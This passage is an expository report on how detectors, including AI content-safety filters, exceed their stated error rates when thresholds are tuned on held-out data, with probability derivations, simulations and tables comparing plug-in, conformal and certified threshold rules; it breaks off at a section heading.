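# How often detectors exceed their stated error rates when thresholds are set on held-out data

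## Detectors, thresholds and risk budgets

A detector is a program that gives each case a numerical score and acts on the case when the score crosses a fixed threshold. Spam filters, fraud alarms, many medical screening tests and the filters that keep harmful requests away from AI chatbots all work this way. Operators usually choose the threshold by trying candidates on a sample of labelled cases and keeping one whose error rate on that sample is at or just under a target, such as 5%. The documentation then often presents the target as the detector's error rate on new cases. The actual rate on new cases is frequently higher than the target, even when they come from the same source as the sample. How frequently depends on the size of the sample, how common bad cases are, how well the score separates them from harmless ones, and which error rate the operator is trying to limit.

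### From score to decision

Iris Content Guard is a filter that the AI company Reflection released in 2026. It reads a user's request to an AI assistant and returns fourteen scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm in its policy (fraud, self-harm, biological weapons and so on). To decide whether a request is harmful at all, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, take the highest of the fourteen scores. The default threshold is 0.5, so the filter flags a request that scores 0.62. If the threshold were 0.7, the same model would let that request pass.

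The operator decides what happens after a flag. Iris is meant for reviewing logged conversations, so a flag sends the conversation to a reviewer. In Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a low-compute probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) covers a setting where nobody is available to take a second look, so the filter has to block any prompt it is unsure about. All these systems accept unflagged cases without further review.

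Harmful and harmless requests overlap in score, so any threshold will misclassify some of them. At 0.5, Iris flagged 199 of the 1,716 harmless requests in Reflection's own evaluation set, or 11.6%. Ovalle and colleagues also tried the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the harmless requests, and at that setting the filter caught 1,162 of 1,479 harmful ones. How much detection an operator gives up for fewer false alarms depends on how well the score separates harmful from harmless requests. The common measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

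### Four rates from one table

For the stricter setting, Ovalle and colleagues give the 5% limit but not the exact number of harmless requests flagged under it. The table of counts uses 85, the most the limit allows out of 1,716.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,162 | 317 | 1,479 |
| Harmless | 85 | 1,631 | 1,716 |
| Total | 1,247 | 1,948 | 3,195 |

Four rates come out of it.

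| Rate | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (type I error) | share of harmless cases that the filter flags | 85 / 1,716 = 5.0% |
| Miss rate (type II error) | share of harmful cases that the filter accepts | 317 / 1,479 = 21.4% |
| Selective risk (false omission rate) | share of accepted cases that are harmful | 317 / 1,948 = 16.3% |
| Acceptance rate (often "coverage") | share of all cases that the filter accepts | 1,948 / 3,195 = 61.0% |

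The miss rate and the selective risk have the same 317 requests on top and differ only in what stands underneath, but they behave very differently. The false-positive rate and the miss rate each stay inside one row of the table. Add ten thousand harmless requests of the same sort to the evaluation set and the miss rate does not move. Selective risk runs down a column and so mixes the two classes, which makes it depend on the base rate, the share of harmful cases in the population. With base rate π, miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

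$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

In the Iris evaluation set, 46% of requests are harmful, which gives the selective risk of 16.3%. With the same filter and threshold, selective risk falls to about 0.2% if 1% of requests are harmful and rises to about 31% if 67% are. Some benchmarks do have a base rate that high; the six test sets that Messoudi and Mansar used range from 44% to 67%. The base rate in ordinary chatbot traffic is presumably far lower, so selective risk measured on a benchmark may be a poor estimate of the risk in that traffic, in either direction.

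Precision, the share of flagged cases that are bad, also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three pools of data with base rates of 100%, 82% and 10.5%. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on the first two pools but was 18.3% on the third. A calculation using the third pool's base rate predicted 17.7%.

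A detector's error rates within each class are stable only while the mix of cases in that class stays the same. If next month's harmless requests include a lot of chemistry homework, the false-positive rate can change even if the base rate does not.

### Two ways to set a threshold without a guarantee

The calibration set is the labelled data that an operator holds out to choose a threshold. (In machine learning, "calibration" also has an unrelated meaning, that scores are accurate probabilities.) The risk budget, written α, is the highest error rate the operator will accept. It can apply to the false-positive rate, the miss rate or the selective risk.

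The plug-in rule picks the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the calibration set is within the budget. If the budget limits false positives, this is the lowest qualifying threshold, because it catches the most harm. Ovalle and colleagues arrived at their 5% setting this way. If the budget limits selective risk, it is the highest qualifying threshold, because it accepts the most cases. Either way, the rule uses as much of the budget as the calibration set allows and leaves no safety margin.

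The score-as-probability rule skips the counting. The operator believes that a request scoring 0.03 is harmful three times in a hundred, and sets the threshold equal to the budget. If the belief is right, this works for selective risk: with a threshold of 0.05, every group of accepted requests is harmful less than 5% of the time, so all of them together are too. (It does nothing for a budget on false positives, since even perfect probabilities don't fix the share of harmless cases above a given score.) Messoudi and Mansar write the general case as an identity. Let a be the average score of the accepted cases, and g the average amount by which the scores understate the harm among those same cases. Then

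$$\text{selective risk} = a + g.$$

Setting the threshold equal to the risk budget is appealing because it needs no labelled data, and some developers advertise their models' scores as well-calibrated probabilities. If the probabilities are accurate, selective risk (the share of accepted requests that are harmful) equals the average score of accepted requests, which is always below the threshold. But if accepted requests score 0.02 on average and 8% of them are harmful, selective risk exceeds a 5% budget. If the scores overstate the harm, the filter blocks far more than it needs to. Only errors below the threshold affect selective risk, so a model whose probabilities look accurate on average over all requests can still be badly wrong about the accepted ones.

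Papers use "Naive" for different rules, which can mislead readers. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited thresholds for detecting machine faults and AI-generated images, and used "Naive" for the plug-in rule. Messoudi and Mansar use "Naive" for the score-as-probability rule and call the plug-in rule "Empirical".

### Budget, measured rate, realised risk

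A single figure of "5%" on a detector's data sheet could refer to any of four quantities:

- the budget, which is a wish;
- the error rate on the calibration set, which the plug-in rule puts at or just under the budget by construction;
- the realised risk, the error rate that the chosen threshold has in the whole population where the detector works, which nobody observes directly;
- the error rate on a test set, meaning fresh labelled cases that played no part in choosing the threshold, which estimates the realised risk with some noise.

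Test results are noisy. If a detector's realised false-positive rate is 5.6%, a test on 1,000 fresh harmless requests should produce 56 flags, give or take about 7. A result of 49 flags would not be unusual, and the detector would appear to pass with a rate of 4.9%.

A violation occurs when the realised risk exceeds the budget. Many experimenters can't observe the realised risk, so they, like Zhou and Wang, count a violation when the test-set estimate exceeds the budget. The two counts can differ when the risk is close to the budget. The excess is the amount by which the risk exceeds the budget, in percentage points, and is 0.6 in the example just given.

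The violation rate is a property of the rule for choosing thresholds rather than of any one threshold. If a hundred teams each collected their own calibration set from the same population and applied the same rule to the same filter, they would get slightly different thresholds and realised risks. The violation rate is the share of those risks that exceed the budget. A single team has one threshold, whose realised risk is either above the budget or not, and the team can't tell which from the calibration set alone. A violation rate should be reported with the size of the excess, because exceeding the budget by twenty percentage points one time in ten could be much more harmful than exceeding it by a fifth of a point half the time.

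Some rules come with a stated limit on the violation rate. That limit is the tolerance, δ:

$$\Pr(\text{realised risk} > \alpha) \le \delta,$$

where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. Both α and δ are usually small percentages and people mix them up easily. A budget of 5% with a tolerance of 10% means that at most one calibration in ten may end with a threshold whose realised risk is above 5%. It does not mean an error rate of up to 10%. Certified rules achieve this by accepting a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its risk fits the budget, and by returning no threshold if none qualifies. Their guarantees generally need calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable: one could swap them around without changing their joint distribution.

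### Where the problem was recognised

Two lines of research ran into this separately, one working on within-class errors and the other on selective risk.

The older theory is the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, which caps the false-alarm probability and then chooses the test with the lowest probability of a miss. The classical version assumes that the probability distributions of both classes are known, so the cap can be absolute. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, built on earlier theory by Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel to study the case where only labelled examples are available. They wrote that "unfavorable training samples, however unlikely, can lead to arbitrarily poor performance", so any bound can hold only with high probability or on average. They also noted a practical advantage of limiting a within-class rate such as false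 alarms, which is that it doesn't require knowing the base rate. Class frequencies in the data often differ from those in the field. For example, patients at a cancer research institution are not a representative sample of the public.

Practice did not follow the theory very closely. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) described capping the error rate on the sample as common and intuitive, but found in a simulation that the true error rate exceeded the cap about half the time. This report uses the terms "violation rate" and "tolerance" as their paper does.

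The other line starts with the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for declining and the relation between errors and rejections. The survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguishes declining because a case is ambiguous from declining because it is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's analysis assumed full knowledge of the class probabilities, which is usually unavailable in real problems (*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, 2010). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and the score-as-probability rule also depends on accurate probabilities.

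In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Geifman and El-Yaniv have the user specify a target for selective risk and a tolerance. Their method then looks for a threshold that meets both while declining as few cases as possible. The scores must rank cases sensibly but don't have to be probabilities. Earlier work on neural networks required the user to set penalties for errors and for declining. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought these were hard to set in many applications, giving the example of the penalty for disengaging an autopilot.

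### A false sense of safety

The plug-in rule tunes a threshold until the error rate on the calibration set is below α. Zhou and Wang say that reporting such a system as "risk-controlled" creates a "false sense of safety". In their synthetic trials with a 5% budget, thresholds set this way exceeded the budget in 49–73% of runs. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the plug-in rule doesn't guarantee that the error rate will stay within budget. A certified rule with a tolerance of 10% does guarantee that at most 10% of repeated calibrations end in violation, so a violation rate of 30% would mean there was a bug in the code or a false assumption about the data.

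The harm comes from reading a measured error rate as a limit on future errors. If a filter flagged 5% of 1,716 harmless requests at a given threshold, that result is true of the sample, but the claim that the filter flags at most 5% of harmless requests is a prediction based only on that sample. An operator who receives a million harmless requests a day and staffs for 50,000 false alarms will get 56,000 if the actual rate is 5.6%. Had the data sheet called the 5% an estimate, the operator could have planned for a margin.

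Some authors do word this carefully. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a prompt filter, uses the threshold that performed best on the evaluation prompts and labels the resulting values exploratory. Ovalle and colleagues state that they chose their 5% thresholds on the same items they scored. They repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which tested each threshold on items it was not fitted to, and no model's detection rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. This supports their ranking of the filters but does not show how often a threshold chosen this way would flag more than 5% of new harmless requests. They advise users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false-positive rates in production may differ from those on the benchmark. This is sound advice, but a team that follows it with the plug-in rule still has no guarantee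 that the false-positive rate will stay within its target.

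## Probability theory: why a threshold set at the target rate fails about half the time

Suppose a team calibrates a filter on its own traffic. It scores 200 harmless conversations and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of them. How often will the filter go on to flag more than 5% of new harmless conversations? For a budget on the false-positive rate there is an exact answer, about 58% of the time, and it takes only a few lines of probability to get there. The answer depends on the number of harmless calibration cases, the number of them above the threshold, and the budget. It doesn't depend on the AUC or the base rate, so a much better filter would exceed its budget just as often. (Budgets on selective risk behave differently. The 49–73% that Zhou and Wang found is for selective risk, and it varied with the base rate.)

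### From calibration scores to the realised rate

A filter's developers have n harmless calibration cases, drawn independently from the same population as the harmless cases the filter will process later. They must train the scorer on other data. We assume for now that the scores are continuous, so no two cases tie. The developers set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration score, and the filter raises an alarm for any case that scores above it. This leaves n − k calibration scores above the threshold.

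1. For each calibration case, let V be the share of the whole harmless population that scores higher than it does. Nobody can observe V, but it must follow a uniform distribution between 0 and 1: a random harmless case has a 5% chance of being among the top-scoring 5% of harmless cases, a 20% chance of being among the top 20%, and so on. This is true whatever the distribution of the scores looks like, which is why that distribution plays no further part.
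2. If the threshold sits at the score of a particular calibration case, the realised false-positive rate is that case's V, by definition. High scores go with low values of V, so the case with the k-th smallest score has the (n − k + 1)-th smallest V.
3. The realised rate R is therefore the (n − k + 1)-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. For R to land close to some value r, n − k of the numbers must fall below r, one must fall at r, and the other k − 1 must fall above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density

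$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!\,(k-1)!}\; r^{\,n-k}(1-r)^{k-1},$$

which is the beta distribution with parameters n − k + 1 and k. Its mean is (n − k + 1)/(n + 1).

4. R exceeds the budget α exactly when no more than n − k of the V values are at or below α. Each V is at or below α with probability α, independently of the others, so

$$\Pr(R>\alpha)=\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le n-k\big)=\sum_{j=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

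Tong and colleagues prove the last formula, which they write in terms of the scores below the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) also use the beta distribution, for the false-positive rate of outlier detectors, in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* for engineering models that attach an error margin to each prediction. Their "coverage" is the share of future scores at or below the threshold, which here is one minus the false-positive rate.

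The ideal threshold is the one with exactly 5% of the harmless population above it. Among 200 calibration scores, the number above the ideal threshold averages 10 and typically varies by about 3 in either direction. If a sample contains 11 or more such scores, the plug-in rule has to set a higher threshold than the ideal to keep the sample's rate within 5%, and the realised rate is below 5%. If the sample contains 10 or fewer, the rule sets a lower threshold than the ideal, and the realised rate is above 5%. Violations therefore come from samples with too few high-scoring harmless cases. Such a sample looks favourable to the team because it allows a lower threshold that catches more harm.

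Many detectors round their scores or produce only a few distinct values, which creates ties. The binomial formula then gives an upper bound on the violation rate instead of its exact value, as long as the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, the bound no longer holds.

The same derivation works for the miss rate, with harmful calibration cases in place of harmless ones and the order of the scores reversed. For either rate, n counts only the cases of the relevant class, so a calibration set of 2,000 conversations with 40 harmful ones gives n = 40 for the miss rate.

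### Two hundred harmless scores and a 5% budget

With n = 200 and α = 5%, the plug-in rule sets the threshold at the 190th smallest score, which leaves 10 scores above it. The table uses the formulas above to compare this threshold with three stricter choices.

| Calibration scores above the threshold | Average realised rate | Violation rate | Chance of a realised rate above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
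| 10 (plug-in rule) | 5.47% | 58.3% | 16.6% |
| 9 (split-conformal rank) | 4.98% | 45.5% | 10.1% |
| 7 | 3.98% | 21.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 2.99% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

The plug-in rule's mean realised rate is 11/201, or 5.47%, which exceeds the target even though the error rate on the calibration set is exactly 5%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues give a general formula for this bias, which in the present notation is (1 − α)/(n + 1) whenever αn is a whole number. The bias is less than half a percentage point here and shrinks quickly as n grows. Most of the violations occur because the realised rate varies from one calibration set to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points.

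Leaving 9 scores above the threshold instead of 10 removes the bias but still gives a violation rate of 45%. To get the violation rate below 10%, the team has to leave only 5, because leaving 6 gives 12.4%. Leaving 5 gives an average realised rate of 3%, only about three fifths of the allowed rate. The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues chooses this number automatically for any tolerance, provided the calibration set is large enough.

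The 58% violation rate depends partly on 200 being a multiple of 20. With 199 harmless scores, flagging 10 would be 5.03%, just over budget, so the plug-in rule flags only 9 and the violation rate drops to 46%. The effect is much larger in small samples, where the violation rate is 38% with 19 harmless scores and 74% with 20. As n grows, these jumps shrink and the violation rate approaches one half. Whenever αn is a whole number, the plug-in rule violates the budget at least half the time, because αn is then the median of the binomial distribution.

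The Iris evaluation set described earlier contains 1,716 harmless requests, and the strict setting flagged at most 85 of them. If those requests were independent draws from a population, a threshold chosen this way would flag more than 5% of that population about 49% of the time and more than 6% about 3.5% of the time. These figures account only for sampling error, and the error from differences between the benchmark and real traffic could easily be larger.

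### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

The threshold that leaves 9 scores above it comes from split conformal prediction, a widely used method for attaching error guarantees to the output of any model. The method sets the threshold at the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is 191 in the example. If a new harmless case is ranked by score among the 200 calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places. It triggers the alarm only if it takes one of the top 10, so its chance of a false alarm is 10/201, just under the 5% target.

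The usual conformal guarantee is valid, but its probability covers two random draws at once, the new case and the calibration set. A team draws its calibration set once and then applies the resulting threshold to every later case. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes a deployed system's realised rate as a single draw from a beta distribution. The guarantee fixes only the mean of that distribution. In the paper's example, with 30 calibration scores and a budget of 10%, the conformal threshold leaves 2 scores above it. The average realised rate is 9.7%, but the rate exceeds 15% in about 15% of calibrations and 20% in about 4%.

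Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues report that, with a calibration set of 100 and the same 10% target rate, around 46% of conformal thresholds have a realised rate above 10%, and around 10% have one above 14%. The binomial formula gives 45% and 9%. They also simulated 10,000 calibration sets, and the realised rates closely matched the predicted beta distribution.

Bates and colleagues explain the difference with the example of a researcher who buys an expensive data set to build an outlier detector. An average guarantee means that the method works on average across many researchers with different data sets, which, they write, "may not feel fully satisfactory for any one of them". The researcher would like a rule with a small tolerance δ, so that this particular data set is unlikely to be one of the bad ones.

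An average guarantee is sometimes the right one to ask for. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers with similar traffic, and each calibrates the same filter on 200 harmless cases of their own. The conformal threshold keeps the vendor's total false alarms very close to 4.98% of harmless cases, which is the figure the vendor needs to staff a shared review team. But about 455 of the customers will have a filter with a false alarm rate above 5%, and each of those filters will stay above 5% until someone recalibrates it. The vendor's average is of little use to a customer whose own reviewers have to handle the alarms.

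Developers of safety systems still rely on average guarantees, and some say so explicitly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study filters that check a robot's planned actions and replace dangerous ones with a backup manoeuvre. They set the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out unsafe actions, so the budget α (δ in their paper) applies to misses. They state that the bound is an average over calibration sets and new actions and does not hold for each fixed calibration set. Without that caveat, a reader could easily mistake the bound for a limit on how often a particular robot's filter will accept an unsafe action. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), on predicting the states a control system can reach, instead uses the stricter kind of guarantee and uses the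 beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases that guarantee requires.

When two teams use the plug-in rule with a 5% target and 200 untied scores each, both thresholds flag exactly 10 calibration cases. Both teams therefore report an error rate of 5.0%, even if one filter's actual rate on new data will be 3% and the other's 8%.

Only fresh data can tell the two teams apart. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, distinguishes the variation between thresholds fitted on different samples from the noise in measuring a rate on a finite test set. On 1,000 fresh harmless cases, the test noise around a 5% rate is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the variation between plug-in calibrations on 200 cases. A bigger test set reduces only the test noise. If a filter's realised rate is 6.5%, testing it on a million harmless cases will measure that rate very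 precisely but won't bring it within budget.

### A simulation, and why cross-validation did not help

Tong and colleagues tested the plug-in rule in a simulation. Harmless scores followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores followed the same distribution shifted up by 2, which gives an AUC of about 0.92. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with roughly half the cases harmless. For each data set, they applied the plug-in rule with a 5% budget and calculated the threshold's realised rate directly from the normal distribution, which avoided test noise. Only about half of the thresholds had a realised rate within the budget.

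The simulation agrees with the formula, which predicts a violation rate between 47% and 55% for around 500 harmless cases, depending on how the exact number rounds. The simulation meets all the assumptions of the derivation, so it checks the algebra more than it provides separate evidence about real detectors.

They then tried five-fold cross-validation, a standard remedy for overfitting. They split the harmless cases into five equal groups, measured the error rate of each candidate threshold in each group, and averaged the five rates. About half of the resulting thresholds again exceeded the budget. Because nothing is trained on the other four groups, the average of the five rates is just the rate in the whole sample, and the procedure returns practically the same threshold as before. Cross-validation helps when a scorer has memorised its training data and gives misleadingly good scores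 on it. But it uses the same harmless cases, and if too few of them happen to score high, dividing them into groups won't reveal this.

In a further experiment with the same distributions, Tong and colleagues chose thresholds from ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. They took candidate thresholds from one data set, measured their error rates on a second, and chose the candidate at the 5% mark or the next stricter one. None of the chosen thresholds had an error rate above 5% on the second data set, yet about 30% had a realised rate above 5%. Under the formula, the share would be closer to one half, and taking the next stricter candidate seems to explain only a little of the difference. Because the second data set was used to choose the threshold, it served as a calibration set, and the error rate measured on it was at most 5% by construction.

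In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) repeat the warning against tuning the error rate on the sample to the target, which they call "very tempting".

### Is the excess too small to matter?

A violation rate of one half may be less serious than it sounds, because a realised rate of 5.01% counts as a violation and hardly anyone would notice it. Whether violations are usually that small depends on the size of the calibration set. The table shows the plug-in rule with a 5% budget.

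| Harmless calibration scores | Violation rate | Average excess among violations | Chance of a realised rate above 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% | 1.5 points | 34% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0.6 points | 10% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 0.18 points | below 0.01% |

When a filter calibrated on 10,000 harmless scores exceeds its target false-alarm rate, it does so by only 0.18 percentage points on average, or 1,800 extra false alarms per million harmless requests. With 200 scores, the average excess is 1.5 points, or 15,000 extra false alarms per million, and one calibration in fourteen produces an actual false-alarm rate above 8%.

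The two columns behave differently because the standard deviation of the realised rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

which is 1.5 percentage points for n = 200 and 0.22 for n = 10,000. Fifty times as much data makes the spread about seven times narrower. (Noonan shows that the spread is usually wider if calibration cases come in related groups.) But the plug-in rule aims at the budget itself, so roughly half of the distribution lies above the budget however narrow it gets. More data makes the violations smaller without making them much rarer.

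The share of thresholds that fail and the average realised rate can each mislead when reported alone. A reader who knows only that half of all thresholds fail might reject a filter calibrated on 10,000 cases, even though its realised rate will almost certainly be between 4.4% and 5.6%. With 200 cases, the average realised rate is 5.5%, which might seem near enough to the target, but a third of such calibrations end above 6%.

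With 10,000 scores, the plug-in rule's excess over the target is usually small, and making violations much rarer loses little detection. Leaving 471 scores above the threshold instead of 500 lowers the violation rate from 51% to about 9.5%, while the average realised rate is still 4.7%. With 200 scores, getting the violation rate below 10% means lowering the average rate to 3%, which loses a good deal more detection. The case for keeping the plug-in rule is therefore weak even where its violations are mild, particularly if a contract or a regulator treats 5% as a hard limit.

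Low budgets need far more data. Bates and colleagues point out that the spread of the realised rate, relative to the budget, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\alpha}},$$

so what matters is the number of harmless calibration cases one expects to find above the ideal threshold, and not the total. They compare budgets of 10% and 1% for the conformal rank with 1,600 harmless scores. By the binomial formula, the 10% budget leads to a realised rate above 12% in only about 0.5% of calibrations, whereas the 1% budget leads to a rate above 1.5% in about 3%.

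A calibration set of 10,000 can therefore be small when the target rate is low. A filter that screens all the traffic of a large service might have a false-positive target of 0.1%, because even that means a thousand false alarms per million harmless requests. With 10,000 harmless scores, the plug-in rule leaves 10 above the threshold, as it does with 200 scores and a 5% target, and the violation rate is again 58%. In about 18% of calibrations, the realised rate is more than 0.14%, which means over 400 false alarms per million harmless requests on top of the planned thousand.

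## Simulation: how base rate and score quality change the violation rate

A budget on selective risk limits the share of accepted cases that are bad. Under such a budget, the plug-in rule's violation rate depends on the base rate, the quality of the score, and the size of the calibration set. Zhou and Wang applied the rule to simulated scores and found violation rates from 0% to 73%. The rate can be well above one half because the rule searches many thresholds for the most permissive one that looks safe, so it tends to pick one where the sample happens to contain too few bad cases.

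### Why the search favours lucky thresholds

To set a threshold with the plug-in rule, a team sorts its labelled calibration cases by score, lowest first, and tracks the share of bad cases as it moves up the list. The rule returns the last point where that share is within budget, however often the share exceeded the budget earlier. A 5% budget allows one bad case for every 20 accepted. If the first 14 cases are harmless and the 15th is bad, the bad share is 1/15, or 6.7%, and a threshold at that point fails. Five more harmless cases bring the share down to 1/20, and a threshold there passes. If the 21st case is bad, the share rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and it takes another 19 harmless cases in a row to bring it back to 5%.

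With a false-positive budget, by contrast, the rate can cross 5% only once as the threshold falls, because lowering the threshold can only add flagged harmless cases, while the total number of harmless cases in the sample stays the same. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain the difference for systems that answer only the questions they are fairly sure about. Accepting a correct answer lowers the measured risk, while accepting a wrong one raises it. Their method returns a threshold only if every stricter one also passes, which rules out isolated thresholds that pass by chance.

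The ideal threshold is the most permissive one whose realised risk is within budget. If bad cases become steadily more common as the score rises, every more permissive threshold exceeds the budget, but the nearest ones exceed it only slightly, and a sample of a few hundred cases can easily make one of them look safe. The plug-in rule ends in a violation if any threshold that exceeds the budget looks safe in the sample.

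Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, work out an extreme case. Suppose there are m unsafe thresholds, and each has an independent chance q of looking safe on the calibration set. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With q = 5% and m = 20, this is already 64%. Thresholds on a single score are far from independent, because neighbouring ones accept nearly the same cases and mostly pass or fail together, so the effect in practice is smaller. It also grows slowly. With 1,000 calibration cases, the worst-case bound of Aldirawi and colleagues on the average excess is 5.6 percentage points for 100 candidate thresholds and 6.1 points for 200. They prove that, for the conformal version of the rule, no bound of a better order than

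$$\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}}$$

can hold for all distributions.

How much the search matters for a detector depends on how long the bad share stays near the budget as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bounds the average excess by counting how often the running error rate falls in a thin band just above the budget. He expects this to be rare for scores that rank cases reasonably well. He tested the uncorrected rule on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted images. The average accuracy was only slightly below 90%, but about half of the individual calibrations could still have missed the target.

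Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, give a rough argument for the violation rate of one half. If the realised risk changes smoothly with the threshold and its estimates are approximately normal, the rule stops near the threshold where the true risk equals the budget, so the risk on new data will fall above or below the budget about equally often. They call this a heuristic rather than a theorem because the search makes the thresholds dependent on one another. One half is therefore a sensible starting guess for selective risk, and the search raises the rate from there.

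Detectors sometimes exceed their stated error rates by a wide margin. In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) used classifiers that need little compute to find rare events in months of video, such as a hummingbird at a flower. They set an existing method to return records of which at least 90% would be genuine matches, but in more than half of 100 runs, less than 65% were. They attribute this to chance differences between the labels in the sample and the classifier's scores, and to the testing of many thresholds at once.

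### Choosing between detectors on the same data

Teams often compare several detectors on one calibration set and keep the best, which adds a second search on top of the first. Suppose five equally good detectors each have a one-half chance of exceeding the error budget, and their errors are independent. At least one of the five thresholds will then exceed the budget 97% of the time. If the team keeps the detector that accepts the most cases, it will tend to pick one that exceeds the budget. Real detectors make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure is lower, but choosing among several still raises the chance of exceeding the budget.

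Choosing among several filters makes false-positive budgets vulnerable too. A team that sets five filters to a 5% false-positive rate and keeps the one with the highest detection rate will favour a filter whose threshold came out too low, so that its true false-positive rate is above 5%.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, has 315 candidate combinations of five scoring methods, 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes, and its confidence bounds have to hold for all of them at once. A team that informally picked the best combination and reported only its error rate would be leaving out the fact that it had tested 315.

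Medical researchers have measured a closely related effect. Many studies of the PHQ-9, a depression screening questionnaire, pick the cutoff that works best on their own patients and then report its accuracy on those same patients. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as a complete population and drew 1,000 artificial studies of each size from it. They chose cutoffs to maximize the sum of sensitivity (the share of depressed people the test detects) and specificity, not to meet a risk budget.

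| Participants per study | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The overstatement is relative to the true sensitivity of the population's best cutoff. Specificity stayed within one point of its true value. Only about one participant in ten had major depression, so a study of 200 people estimated sensitivity from about 20 of them. That is a normal size for the field. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 such studies with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression.

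### Zhou and Wang's synthetic audit

Zhou and Wang drew harmless scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and bad scores from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5. This separation gives an AUC of 0.86. They used base rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and budgets of 5%, 10% and 20%. In each of 100 repetitions, they chose a threshold on 200 calibration cases and measured its selective risk on 5,000 fresh test cases.

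The first four columns of the table give their design and results. The last column, calculated from the two normal distributions, shows what a team with unlimited data could accept.

| Base rate | Budget | Violation rate | Mean acceptance rate, plug-in rule | Acceptance rate, ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 49% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
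| 0.3 | 5% | 73% | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 63% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 59% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 70% | 16.8% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 58% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 54% | 45.4% | 45.1% |

(The certified rules in the same audit had no violations, though in many settings they accepted almost nothing.)

These rates include test noise because Zhou and Wang scored violations on test data. At base rate 0.5 with a 5% budget, the rule accepted about 840 of the 5,000 test cases on average. A realised risk of 5% would vary by about 0.75 percentage points between such tests.

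When the base rate is 0.1 and the budget is 10%, no threshold can have a realised risk above the budget, since even accepting everything gives a risk of exactly 10%. The true violation rate is therefore zero, but 9 of the 100 repetitions showed a violation, all because of noise in the test set. A test set of 5,000 cases contains 500 bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 21. When it contains a few more than 500, a filter that accepts nearly everything appears to exceed the budget.

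A violation rate measured over only 100 runs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when the true rate is near one half, so the audit is not evidence that a base rate of 0.3 is worse than 0.5. The violation rates at both differ from the 49% at base rate 0.1 by more than sampling error would explain.

### Selective risk under two normal distributions

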